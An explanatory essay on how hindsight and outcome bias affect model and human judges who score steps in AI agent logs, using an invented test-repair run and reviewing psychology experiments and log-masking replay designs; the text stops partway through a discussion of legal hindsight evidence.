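# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging an AI agent's progress, and the replay designs meant to reduce it

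## Agent runs, logs and the three questions a judge can be asked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, opening files, clicking through web pages or calling other software, and using the results to choose its next action. Developers and researchers review the records of this work, often step by step, to find out whether the agent was making progress, and many now use a second language model as the reviewer. The reviewer usually works after the fact and may know how the attempt ended. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias) and to rate a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker's information was the same (outcome bias). Replay designs, which hide or re-run what came after a step, are meant to reduce both biases. Whether a reviewer has made either error depends on what the reviewer was trying to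 judge.

### Runs and logs

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. During a run, the model works through an agent harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as the software that processes inputs, manages the model's tool calls and returns results. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

The run itself is a loop. The agent starts from an instruction and a first observation and chooses an action. The environment (a code repository, a web shop, a desktop) changes accordingly and returns a new observation, and the agent chooses again, until it stops or exhausts its budget of steps. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write a run as the sequence

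τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, o_T, a_T),

where u is the instruction, each o an observation and each a an action. The environment gives the finished run a single reward between 0 and 1. A step is one action together with the observation it returns.

The agent never sees the whole environment. Xi and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker gets observations of a state it cannot inspect directly. For example, the state includes a settings file that the agent has not opened, even though the agent doesn't know what the file contains. Much of the difficulty in judging a step fairly comes from this difference between the full state and what the agent knows.

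A log is the written record of a run, also called a transcript, trace or trajectory. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking model judges of agent work, calls a single step a "span". A log normally contains the task, the agent's messages and commands, and the output of each command. It may also contain the agent's reasoning. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents each step of a coding agent as thought, action and observation, but omits the thought for logs from OpenHands, a harness that does not expose explicit reasoning.

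Whether an agent succeeded depends on the state of the environment, not on its closing message. When an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. For coding agents, success is usually determined by tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tasks from public Python repositories, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others.

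### Why score single steps

One reason to read an agent's log is debugging. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the log to the execution trace of an ordinary program, in that engineers read it to find which component or step caused a failure and then fix it. Anthropic's staff also read logs, partly to learn whether an agent that failed a task made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

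An agent that is making no progress can use more compute with each step, because the model may have to reprocess a growing history. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) present monitors that predict failure early and abort the run, but a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder intervention, switching to a stronger model when its monitor finds the agent stuck.

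Developers also use step scores in training. A reward based only on the outcome gives every action in a run the same credit, including useful actions in a failed run and useless ones in a successful run. Step scores can separate the useful actions from the useless ones. People could label each step, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes such labels as prohibitively expensive for agent tasks, which is one reason developers use model judges.

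The reviewer judges the run at a different time in each of these uses. A monitor that must decide at step 8 whether to abort can use only the first eight steps, while an engineer who reads the log the next morning can see the whole run. In training, scoring can wait until the run is over, so the designers can choose how much of the run to show the reviewer.

### A test repair in twelve steps

In an invented example run, an agent's task is to make one failing test in a code repository pass. The test loads a file of customer records through a parser (a routine that splits text into fields) and checks the result.

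| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | Error: the parser rejects an empty field |
| 2 | Open the parser | The code raises an error on any empty field |
| 3 | Open the data file | Some customers have no phone number |
| 4 | Edit the parser to accept empty fields | File saved |
| 5–8 | Rerun the test, reread the parser, rerun the test twice more | The test still fails each time |
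| 9 | Open the settings file | The settings name the comma as separator; the data use semicolons |
| 10 | Correct the separator | File saved |
| 11 | Rerun the test | The test passes |
| 12 | Submit the repair | The full test suite runs |

The run has two versions, which are identical through step 9. In the successful version, the agent changes the separator for this one file at step 10, and the full test suite passes. In the failed version, it changes the separator for the whole project, which breaks a different test that relied on commas, so the run counts as a failure under the usual rule for coding tasks. In both versions, the repaired test needs the edit at step 4 as well as the separator change, because without that edit the parser would still reject every customer who has no phone number.

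### Three questions about step 4

**Decision quality** is how reasonable a step was given only what the agent could know at the time. By step 4 the agent had seen an error about an empty field, the code that raised the error, and records with fields missing. The edit was a sensible response to that evidence, though a very careful engineer might have checked the settings first. The discovery at step 9 and the result at step 12 came later, so they don't affect how reasonable the edit was.

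Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give a strict form of this question for actions that change something outside the agent. Let R(a) be the set of facts that action a requires. Then

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a.

Their example is a refund for a duplicate charge. An agent that looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2 may pay the right amount to the right customer, and the rules may permit it, but the refund is still unsupported because the agent never established the facts about C2. Similarly, if the agent in the test repair had skipped steps 2 and 3 and guessed, it could have made an identical and equally useful edit, but the decision would have been worse. The criterion covers only what the agent had observed, since a log cannot show what the model internally relied on. It may also be too strict for file edits, because an agent can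 undo an edit, so trying one on partial evidence is often sensible, unlike issuing a refund.

**Realised contribution** is whether the step in fact helped or hurt in this run. A natural test is to imagine the step removed. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses this test in its labelling instructions. An action is critical if removing it would lose something necessary from the path the run actually took, such as a required change of state or a decisive diagnosis. It is exploratory if the final path did not need it but it changed what a competent agent should believe or do next, and noisy if removing it would lose nothing of value. By these definitions, the edit at step 4 is critical in the successful version. The first rerun at step 5 is arguably exploratory, since it showed that the edit was not enough, and the later reruns are noisy.

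For the failed version, we need a convention for whether a step can count as helpful when the run never succeeds. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tell model judges that it can: "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress." They also tell them that a later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful. Under this convention, step 4 helped in both versions. The convention also has practical support, since Wang and colleagues recover the code edits from aborted runs and offer them to a fresh attempt, which would be pointless if failure made all earlier work worthless.

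An edit's realised contribution can also fall to zero without any change in decision quality. Suppose that at step 10 the agent had discarded the hand-written parser and called a standard library instead. The run might still have succeeded, and the edit would have been just as reasonable, but none of it would have remained in the finished repair.

**Success probability** is the chance that this agent completes the task from a given point. Suppose we save the repository and the agent's history after step 4, then let the agent continue from there a hundred times. It may open the settings file at once in some continuations and never open it in others. If sixty of the hundred succeed, the success probability is about 0.6. Both versions of the run continue from this same point, so they have the same success probability there. That probability depends on the agent and its remaining budget as much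 as on the step, so a weaker agent, or one with only two steps left, would have a lower chance from the same position.

Xi and colleagues call this quantity the promise of a step and write it Q(s_t, a_t), the expected outcome after action a_t in situation s_t. They then define the step's progress as the change in promise. Where actions have fixed effects and no reward arrives before the end, this is

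A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

If the chance of success was 0.45 after step 3 and 0.60 after step 4, the edit made 0.15 of progress. This figure averages over all the ways the run might have continued, including those where the agent later discards the edit, so it is not the edit's realised contribution.

### "Is the agent making progress?"

Suppose someone asks this question at step 8, after three failed reruns. The answer is no if they are asking about decision quality, because rerunning an unchanged test is a poor use of a step. It is yes if they mean realised contribution, at least for the run so far, because half of the repair is already in place, although nothing on the screen shows it. The answer might be "probably" if they mean success probability and this agent tends to look at settings files once its other approaches have failed. Two reviewers could therefore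 agree on every fact about the run and still give opposite answers, because they are judging different things.

Researchers use "progress" in all these ways and in at least one more. Xi and colleagues use it to mean a change in the chance of success. Liu and colleagues give their judges a Progress question, "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?", which is close to realised contribution. Their separate Value question asks for the chance of success if the same agent continues within its remaining budget. Wei and colleagues have a model check whether the steps since the last checkpoint are plausibly advancing toward the goal. This is closer to decision quality because the model can't see how the run ends, and they warn that a step can look reasonable while its consequences appear only several steps later. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective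 Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, use "progress" to mean the percentage of the task that is complete. Their agent estimates it while acting and again after seeing the whole run and its outcome. A completion percentage describes the state of the task and doesn't rate any single step, though the difference between two successive percentages comes close to such a rating.

A score labelled only "progress" is therefore hard to interpret or to call biased. If a judge rates step 4 higher after reading about the settings file, it may have misjudged decision quality or correctly assessed realised contribution.

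### What a judge may know that the agent did not

A judge is the person or model that scores the steps of a recorded run. The score may be a number between 0 and 1 (Liu and colleagues), a yes-or-no verdict on whether a step contains an error (*Counsel*), or the position of the earliest mistake. What the judge sees is a separate choice from what the judge must decide. *trajectory-judge* (2026) varies the two independently. Its judges see either the agent's final reply alone or all the steps, and must either assess the reply or check each step.

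The smallest useful view is the prefix, the part of the log up to the judged step. Studies end it in different places. Liu and colleagues stop at the judged action and leave out the observation it returned. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads the task description, the eight most recent steps with their observations, and the latest step that produced a code change. Including the observation hardly matters for the edit at step 4, which returned only "file saved". It matters a good deal for step 5, where the observation shows that the test still fails. An estimate of the chance of success after the step should include that result, but a judgement of decision quality should exclude it, because the agent had not seen it when it decided to rerun the test.

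Reviewers easily confuse two kinds of information from outside the prefix. An outcome label is an explicit statement that the run succeeded or failed. Later observations are the log entries after the judged step, with or without a label. A judge can have either kind without the other. For example, a judge told only that the repair failed has the label but doesn't know about the separator. Reading steps 5 to 9 and stopping there would reveal the separator, but not which version of the run this is.

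Reviewers usually receive an agent's log and its score together. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores both in one file. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the input, output, target and score among the contents of each sample's record. Docent, a log-review tool from Transluce, imports such scores into the metadata of each run. A reviewer who opens the log to look at step 4 may therefore have the verdict on step 12 available before reading any of the log.

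Masking the success label may not conceal the outcome. Liu and colleagues mask success labels but leave later observations visible. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they replace the final purchase page, which includes a score, with a neutral sentence saying that shopping has ended. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, they keep the last observation because it describes the effect of the final action without reporting success. But a judge who reads that the agent has just put a heated mug on the table it was told to use can still infer that the run succeeded. In the test repair example, a judge may instead infer the wrong outcome. With the label masked and the log cut after step 11, the judge sees the target test pass in both versions and may well conclude that both runs succeeded.

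## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in human judgement

A judge who knows how a run ended, or has inferred it from the log, can misuse that knowledge through hindsight bias or outcome bias. Psychologists have studied both in people since the 1970s, mostly using wars, surgical operations and gambles as the cases to be judged.

### Two errors, and how to tell them apart

**Hindsight bias** concerns what was likely or foreseeable. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, define it as the belief that an event is more predictable once it is known than it was beforehand. Experimenters usually measure it by comparing two groups who read about the same situation, only one of which learns the outcome o:

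hindsight bias = P(o), as estimated by people who know o − P(o), as estimated by people who do not.

Both groups estimate the chance of o as it stood before it happened.

**Outcome bias** concerns how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measure it as

outcome bias = mean rating after a good outcome − mean rating after a bad outcome,

where the decision is the same and the judge has all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. This condition matters because an outcome can affect a rating by two routes. It may raise the judge's estimate of how likely the bad result was, which then makes the decision look worse. That route runs through hindsight bias. Or the outcome may lower the rating directly, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not moved. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities so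 that only the direct route remained.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a reviewer who has read only the first four steps of the test repair gives the agent a 60% chance of success. A second reviewer, who knows that the run failed, says she would have given it 30% at that point. If she still rates the edit at step 4 as a sensible response to the error message, she shows hindsight bias without outcome bias. Now suppose an agent needs a file that is available only from a server documented to fail one request in twenty. The request fails and the run ends. A reviewer who accepts the 5% figure but rates the request as a poor decision shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

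Hindsight bias distorts estimates of success probability, and outcome bias distorts ratings of decision quality. The third question about a step, its realised contribution, is different because judging whether the step helped in a particular run requires looking at what came of it.

### The British and the Gurkhas

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) was the first controlled demonstration of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of the four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of these groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings based on the passage.

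The second and third experiments used the same materials with different instructions. In the second, students who had read an ending were asked to answer as if they did not know what had happened. In the third, they were asked to guess the answers of other students who had not known. The table gives the mean probability for each ending, first from students who had read no ending and then from students who had read that ending.

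| Ending reported | Experiment 1: own estimate | Experiment 2: "as if you did not know" | Experiment 3: other students' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% → 57.2% | 29.4% → 29.8% | 26.4% → 39.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% → 38.4% | 23.5% → 21.7% | 24.5% → 42.6% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% → 48.0% | 34.7% → 31.9% | 29.5% → 26.6% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% → 27.0% | 12.4% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 26.2% |

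Fischhoff ran the first experiment with three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It roughly doubled the estimated odds, and the increase was larger for endings that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. Only 2.1% of the informed students gave the reported ending a probability of 100%.

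The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had read no ending gave it 4.28, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Someone reviewing an agent's log could similarly treat a passing mention of a settings file as an obvious clue after learning that the file mattered.

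The first experiment does not by itself show an error, since a person may learn something about such wars from hearing how one ended. That defence is weaker for the other two experiments, because the students were supposed to answer as someone without the information would, and they mostly failed to do so. In the second experiment, the reported ending still received a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average increase was 9.2 points, which was not statistically significantly different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In the third, the reported ending received a higher probability in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the average increase was 8.7 points.

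The Gurkha war, the example that writers on the subject usually retell, illustrates this failure poorly. As the table shows, students told to answer as if they did not know the outcome clearly raised the probability of one ending, left one almost unchanged and lowered two. The evidence in that experiment comes mainly from the other three events. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result except sampling error.

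### Remembered predictions

In the discussion of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff summarises a separate study he did with Ruth Beyth on people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates and said whether they believed each event had occurred. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

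The two studies are easy to mix up because they share an author and a year. A GreaterWrong page titled *Hindsight bias*, for example, credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth. In the Nixon study, each participant had made a real prediction, so the researchers could compare memory with a record. The informed students in the Gurkha study had never made a prediction, so the researchers compared them with other people. A reviewer who opens a finished log with its score attached is in the same position as those students, because there is no earlier estimate to check the reviewer's claim that the failure was visible at step 4.

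### Do the hindsight results replicate?

Replications of the 1975 paper have concentrated on its second experiment, with mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found the bias. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, gives the average effect as Cohen's d = 0.60, meaning that the informed group's estimates were on average 0.60 standard deviations higher. In a second study, with 608 people, they repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results after learning them, and again found hindsight bias, which FORRT lists as d = 0.40.

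Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, did not replicate the effect with 431 people in Brazil. Their preregistered analysis found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons found a small effect (d = 0.12). The FORRT atlas lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but the result it quotes is almost word for word the one in Seda and colleagues' abstract, and both studies look at depressive symptoms, so they may well describe the same data.

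Two sizeable attempts to repeat one experiment produced a medium effect and an effect close to zero. The evidence for hindsight bias as a whole is much broader. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it, in fields from auditing to medical diagnosis. It is still uncertain how large the bias will be in a new setting when people try to ignore an outcome that means little to them personally.

### The same decision with different results

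In experiments on outcome bias, people judge a decision with stated risks, and researchers vary only the result. In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either his physician or the man decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. In another case, a physician chooses between two diagnostic tests that are equally good on the figures given.

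Medical stories leave some doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. In one, a man must choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Participants learned that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man had no further information. The scale for these gambles ran from −30 to 30.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person saw only one version of the case. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both versions of each case, far apart in the sequence, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it.

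| Decision | Study | Good result | Bad result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the bypass | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | −3 to 3 |
| Patient chooses the bypass | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | −3 to 3 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates the first disease | Baron and Hershey | −0.07 | −1.30 | −3 to 3 |
| Man takes the 80% chance of $300 | Baron and Hershey | 7.5 | −6.5 | −30 to 30 |
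| Physician chooses the bypass | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | −3 to 3 |
| Patient chooses the bypass | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | −3 to 3 |

Across all the matched cases in the first experiment, a good result added 0.70 points to the rating. Aiyer and colleagues calculate effects of d = 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient in the original bypass cases, compared with 1.10 and 0.77 in their own 2023 study. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the original study compared ratings by the same people and the 2023 study compared ratings by different people. But a reviewer who sees one run with one ending is in the same position as the 2023 participants.

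The gamble is the cleanest of these tests because a loss adds no new information about a roulette wheel, which leaves no room for hindsight. Participants still rated the choice 14 points lower after a loss. Their ratings also depended on results that never happened. When the man took the safe $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the rejected gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

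In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey paired the worse decision with the better outcome. Members of a class imagined that another student was choosing card decks on behalf of both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one condition the student drew first from the unknown deck, lost, and switched to the ordinary deck, which was sensible because a black card is evidence that the unknown deck holds more black cards. In the matching condition the student won with the unknown deck and switched anyway, which was a worse decision because a red card is evidence that the deck holds more red cards. After the win, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After the loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

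### What people say about whether outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant outcome bias. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, yet each had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey asked everyone whether outcomes should count and excluded the ratings of those who thought they should. The remaining ratings still showed a bias of 2.90 points on the 60-point scale.

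The 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues casts doubt on one part of this, because only 44 of its 705 participants said that outcomes should definitely or probably not count. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant "definitely yes". The difference may come from the design, since people who have seen the same operation both succeed and fail can easily notice that the decision was identical. It may also come from the participants, as the original eight were students at one university.

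This makes the large effects in the replication harder to interpret. Many participants may have thought the outcome was a proper part of what they were rating, and so answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. The 44 participants who held that outcomes should not count in principle are the better test. They rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64), though with so few people the plausible range for d is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08.

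Neither study included a group that was not told the outcome, so the figures do not show whether success makes a decision look better than it deserves, failure makes it look worse, or both.

### Anaesthetists reviewing anaesthetists

The closest human parallel to reviewing an agent's log is a study of medical case review. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases, covering eight classes of complication, in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent harm, and vice versa. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to use their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as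 appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report of a meeting at which Cheney described the work, adds that each reviewer saw only one version of any case.

When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly harsher on the version with the worse injury.

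These reviewers had training that Baron and Hershey's students lacked, and they were doing a task that members of their profession do for hospitals and courts. They read a written record of someone else's work and judged the conduct rather than the result, as a reviewer of an agent's log does when assessing decision quality. The parallel is limited because both versions of every case ended badly, so the study compares degrees of harm but doesn't cover success. The reviewers also judged the care as a whole, without scoring each step. And because the records gave no fixed probabilities, a permanent injury could have lowered the grade either directly or by making the danger seem more foreseeable.

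Cooper also describes a study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same insurance claims. Their agreement about the quality of care was slight when the injury was temporary and fair to good when the injury was permanent, but some of the higher agreement may reflect a shared tendency to find fault after a severe injury. Similarly, if two reviewers of an agent's log both know that the run failed and both mark step 4 as a mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that the step was wrong.

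### Why knowing the ending changes the judgement

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which people misremember an earlier judgement, as in the Nixon study. The next is inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world. The highest is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own ability to predict. A reviewer who never estimated the agent's chances has no earlier judgement to misremember, but can still believe that the failure was inevitable or that any competent agent would have foreseen it. Experiments have only partly separated the three levels, and Roese and Vohs call the evidence for the scheme sparse.

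At the lowest level, hindsight bias comes mainly from how memory absorbs new information. Learning an outcome activates and strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others dormant. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli (1999) in which some participants read about a romantic encounter that ended in rape, and others read the account without that ending. A week later, those who knew of the rape misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it. This updating is also part of how people learn. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a team led by Groß found in 2023 that people who had learned true values for one set of objects showed hindsight bias about other objects of the same kind, and that this bias was associated with better estimates for new objects.

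The belief that an outcome was inevitable comes more from how people explain it. People looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many results, but when they look back, they start from the result that occurred, search for what produced it, and often settle on a single cause. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone entering from the front could have gone wrong. In the failed version of the test repair, a reader who starts from the broken test goes straight to the project-wide change at step 10 and then to the settings file, but at step 4 the agent had no reason to prefer the settings file to anything else it had not yet opened.

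Roese and Vohs add two influences on how foreseeable an outcome seems. When an outcome is easy to understand, people may take that ease as a sign that it was likely. Their motives also affect their judgement, including the wish to see the world as orderly and the wish to avoid blame.

Outcome bias needs a further explanation, since it appears even when the probabilities are fixed. Baron and Hershey think the main cause is a useful rule applied too widely. Bad results often do come from bad decisions, so the result is a reasonable clue when a judge knows little about what the decision-maker knew. People may keep using it even when they have all the relevant information. Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments it supports, so that a death on the operating table makes people give more weight to the 8% risk. They found this effect for physicians' decisions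 but not for patients' decisions or diagnostic tests, and conclude that it only partly explains the bias. A few participants reasoned that some doctors are simply lucky, which is not a defensible inference.

### What makes the biases larger or smaller

Of the conditions that increase hindsight bias, having an explanation for the outcome has the most support. According to Roese and Vohs, events with a straightforward causal story produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. A surprising result can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Many agent failures are like this. A log can be baffling until the reader reaches a line, such as one about a separator, that makes sense of everything before it. Roese and Vohs also warn that new tools for visualising data may increase hindsight bias. They were not writing about log viewers, but a viewer that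 highlights the step where a run went wrong gives the reader a ready-made causal story.

People who think more thoroughly about a question when they first answer it remember their answer better and show less hindsight bias.

Outcome bias also depends on who is being judged. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, physicians and patients received nearly the same ratings when the operation succeeded, but physicians were rated worse when it failed. Baron and Hershey saw a similar pattern. Perhaps people hold professionals to a stricter standard, or suspect that a physician knew more than the story revealed. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work in medicine that found weaker outcome bias among more senior staff. Seniority evidently does not remove the bias, given the results from practising anaesthetists.

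Some differences in hindsight bias come from the person judging. In two experiments on imagined everyday events, *Hindsight bias in depression* found that people with more depressive symptoms saw negative outcomes as more foreseeable and more inevitable, with no such pattern for positive outcomes. Seda and colleagues found no link between hindsight bias and depressive symptoms, but their scenarios were emotionally neutral.

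### What instructions can do

Fischhoff's second and third experiments in effect tested the simplest remedy, telling people to disregard the ending, and it reduced the average shift only slightly. Warnings about hindsight bias also have little effect. This may be because knowing the outcome has already changed which facts seem relevant. A reviewer who tries to ignore the ending still starts from that changed view of the facts, and may not notice that it has changed.

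The comparable remedy for outcome bias is to persuade people that results are irrelevant to the quality of a decision. But most of Baron and Hershey's participants already believed this and were still biased, as were the 44 people in the 2023 study who believed it. Most participants in the 2023 study thought that results should count. Where most reviewers think the same, a clear definition of decision quality is still worth giving, because it at least ensures that everyone answers the same question.

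Asking people to do something specific works better than asking them to ignore something. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias falls when people consider other causal explanations for the outcome. Considering alternatives interrupts the search for a single cause, so a reviewer of a failed run might list other ways it could have ended from step 4, or other faults that would have produced the same error message.

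The wording of such a request matters, because thinking about alternatives can also increase hindsight bias. Suppose the reviewer of the test repair writes, "If the agent had read the settings file first, it would have passed." That sentence describes a different ending, but it also names one cause and makes the actual result seem to follow from it. Coherent causal stories increase hindsight bias, so an exercise that produces only such sentences could make the bias worse. Asking for several different reasons why the same step might have led to success is less likely to do so, because no single cause can account for all of them.

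Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. A reviewer of an agent's log could likewise read the agent's stated reasoning at a step, if the log contains it, before rating the step. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend that, when a decision turns out badly, people analyse it again from the decision-maker's position at the time.

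Under all these measures, the reviewer still knows the outcome. That is hard to avoid in medical negligence cases, because an expert witness will almost certainly learn that the patient was harmed. Forensic laboratories have more control over what an examiner sees and when, and some withhold information until the examiner has recorded a first judgement. An agent's developer has at least as much control, because software can cut off a log at any step before a reviewer opens it.

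## When later evidence should change the verdict on an earlier step

Cutting off a log keeps the ending from swaying a judge, but it also removes evidence that may be relevant. The argument that a judge should ignore the outcome has four premises:

1. The judge's task is to decide whether the step was reasonable when the agent took it.
2. Whether a step was reasonable depends only on what the agent knew, or could have known, at the time.
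3. The agent did not know how the run would end.
4. The judge knows what the agent knew and can tell what that information supported.

If all four are true, the outcome cannot improve the judgement, although it may distort it.

The argument does not apply to realised contribution, which depends on what happened after the step. A judge who changes her verdict on the parser edit after reading steps 9 to 11 of the test repair is using the right evidence.

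Later evidence can also justify revising an estimate of success probability. The agent's chance of finishing the repair from step 4 depends partly on facts it had not yet discovered, such as the comma in the settings file, so a judge who learns about the comma at step 9 can revise her estimate for step 4. She can also learn a little from whether the repair succeeded. Suppose she thinks the chance was either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, so her estimate is 0.5. A failure is more likely if the chance was 0.3, so it lowers her estimate to 0.42. But if she had already seen the agent succeed in 60 of 100 continuations from step 4, one more failure would lower her estimate only from 0.600 to 0.594.

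The argument is much stronger for decision quality. Its weak point is the assumption that the judge knows what information the agent had and can tell what that information supported. If she lacks either kind of knowledge, later evidence can properly change her verdict by supplying it.

For example, suppose the data file the agent opened at step 3 was full of semicolons, but the judge overlooked them on her first reading. After the discovery at step 9, she may reread step 3 and see that the agent could have suspected the separator before it edited the parser. She may then rate the edit lower because of evidence that was already in the prefix. She still has to ask whether a reader who did not yet know that the semicolons mattered would have noticed them.

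### What a pass or a failure implies about the parser edit

Suppose a judge has read the first four steps and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the edit is right, meaning that a correct repair needs it. She then learns whether the run passed, and nothing else. If the edit is right, the run passes with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, the run passes with probability 0.2, since the agent may still notice the mistake and undo it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

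P(right | pass) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

P(right | failure) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16.

So the result should change her opinion of the edit a great deal. But a probability of 0.16 after the run fails does not make the edit an unreasonable choice. The agent had to act on the evidence available at step 4, which supported a probability of 0.6. An edit that is more likely right than wrong, and easy to undo, is worth trying.

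Before the judge learns the result, she can work out her answer for each outcome. She has a 62% chance of seeing a pass and ending at 0.87, and a 38% chance of seeing a failure and ending at 0.16, so the weighted average is 0.6. A failure doesn't prove the edit unreasonable. If it did, an agent that made the same edit on the same evidence in 100 runs would have decided badly in about 38 of them and well in the rest. A pass doesn't make the decision any better either, since the same edit made as a blind guess would also get 0.87.

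These figures are right only for a judge who knows nothing but the outcome label. In the failed version of the test repair, a judge who saw only "failed" would put the edit at 0.16, although the edit was right. A judge who read steps 9 to 12 would see that the repaired test depended on the edit and that a later change broke a different test. The later observations are therefore much better evidence of realised contribution than the label, and a judge who has them should give the label little or no further weight.

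### When a result is evidence about the decision

Courts often have to judge a decision after it has turned out badly. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, asks when a court should treat the outcome as evidence about the decision. Her test compares how likely the outcome was under each side's account:

likelihood ratio = P(bad outcome | bad decision) / P(bad outcome | good decision).

A ratio of 1 means the outcome is not evidence about whether the decision was good, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. She illustrates this with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly, so the ratio is 3. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 followed bad decisions. So someone who initially thought a decision was 50% likely to be bad should raise that to 75% on learning that it turned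 out badly.

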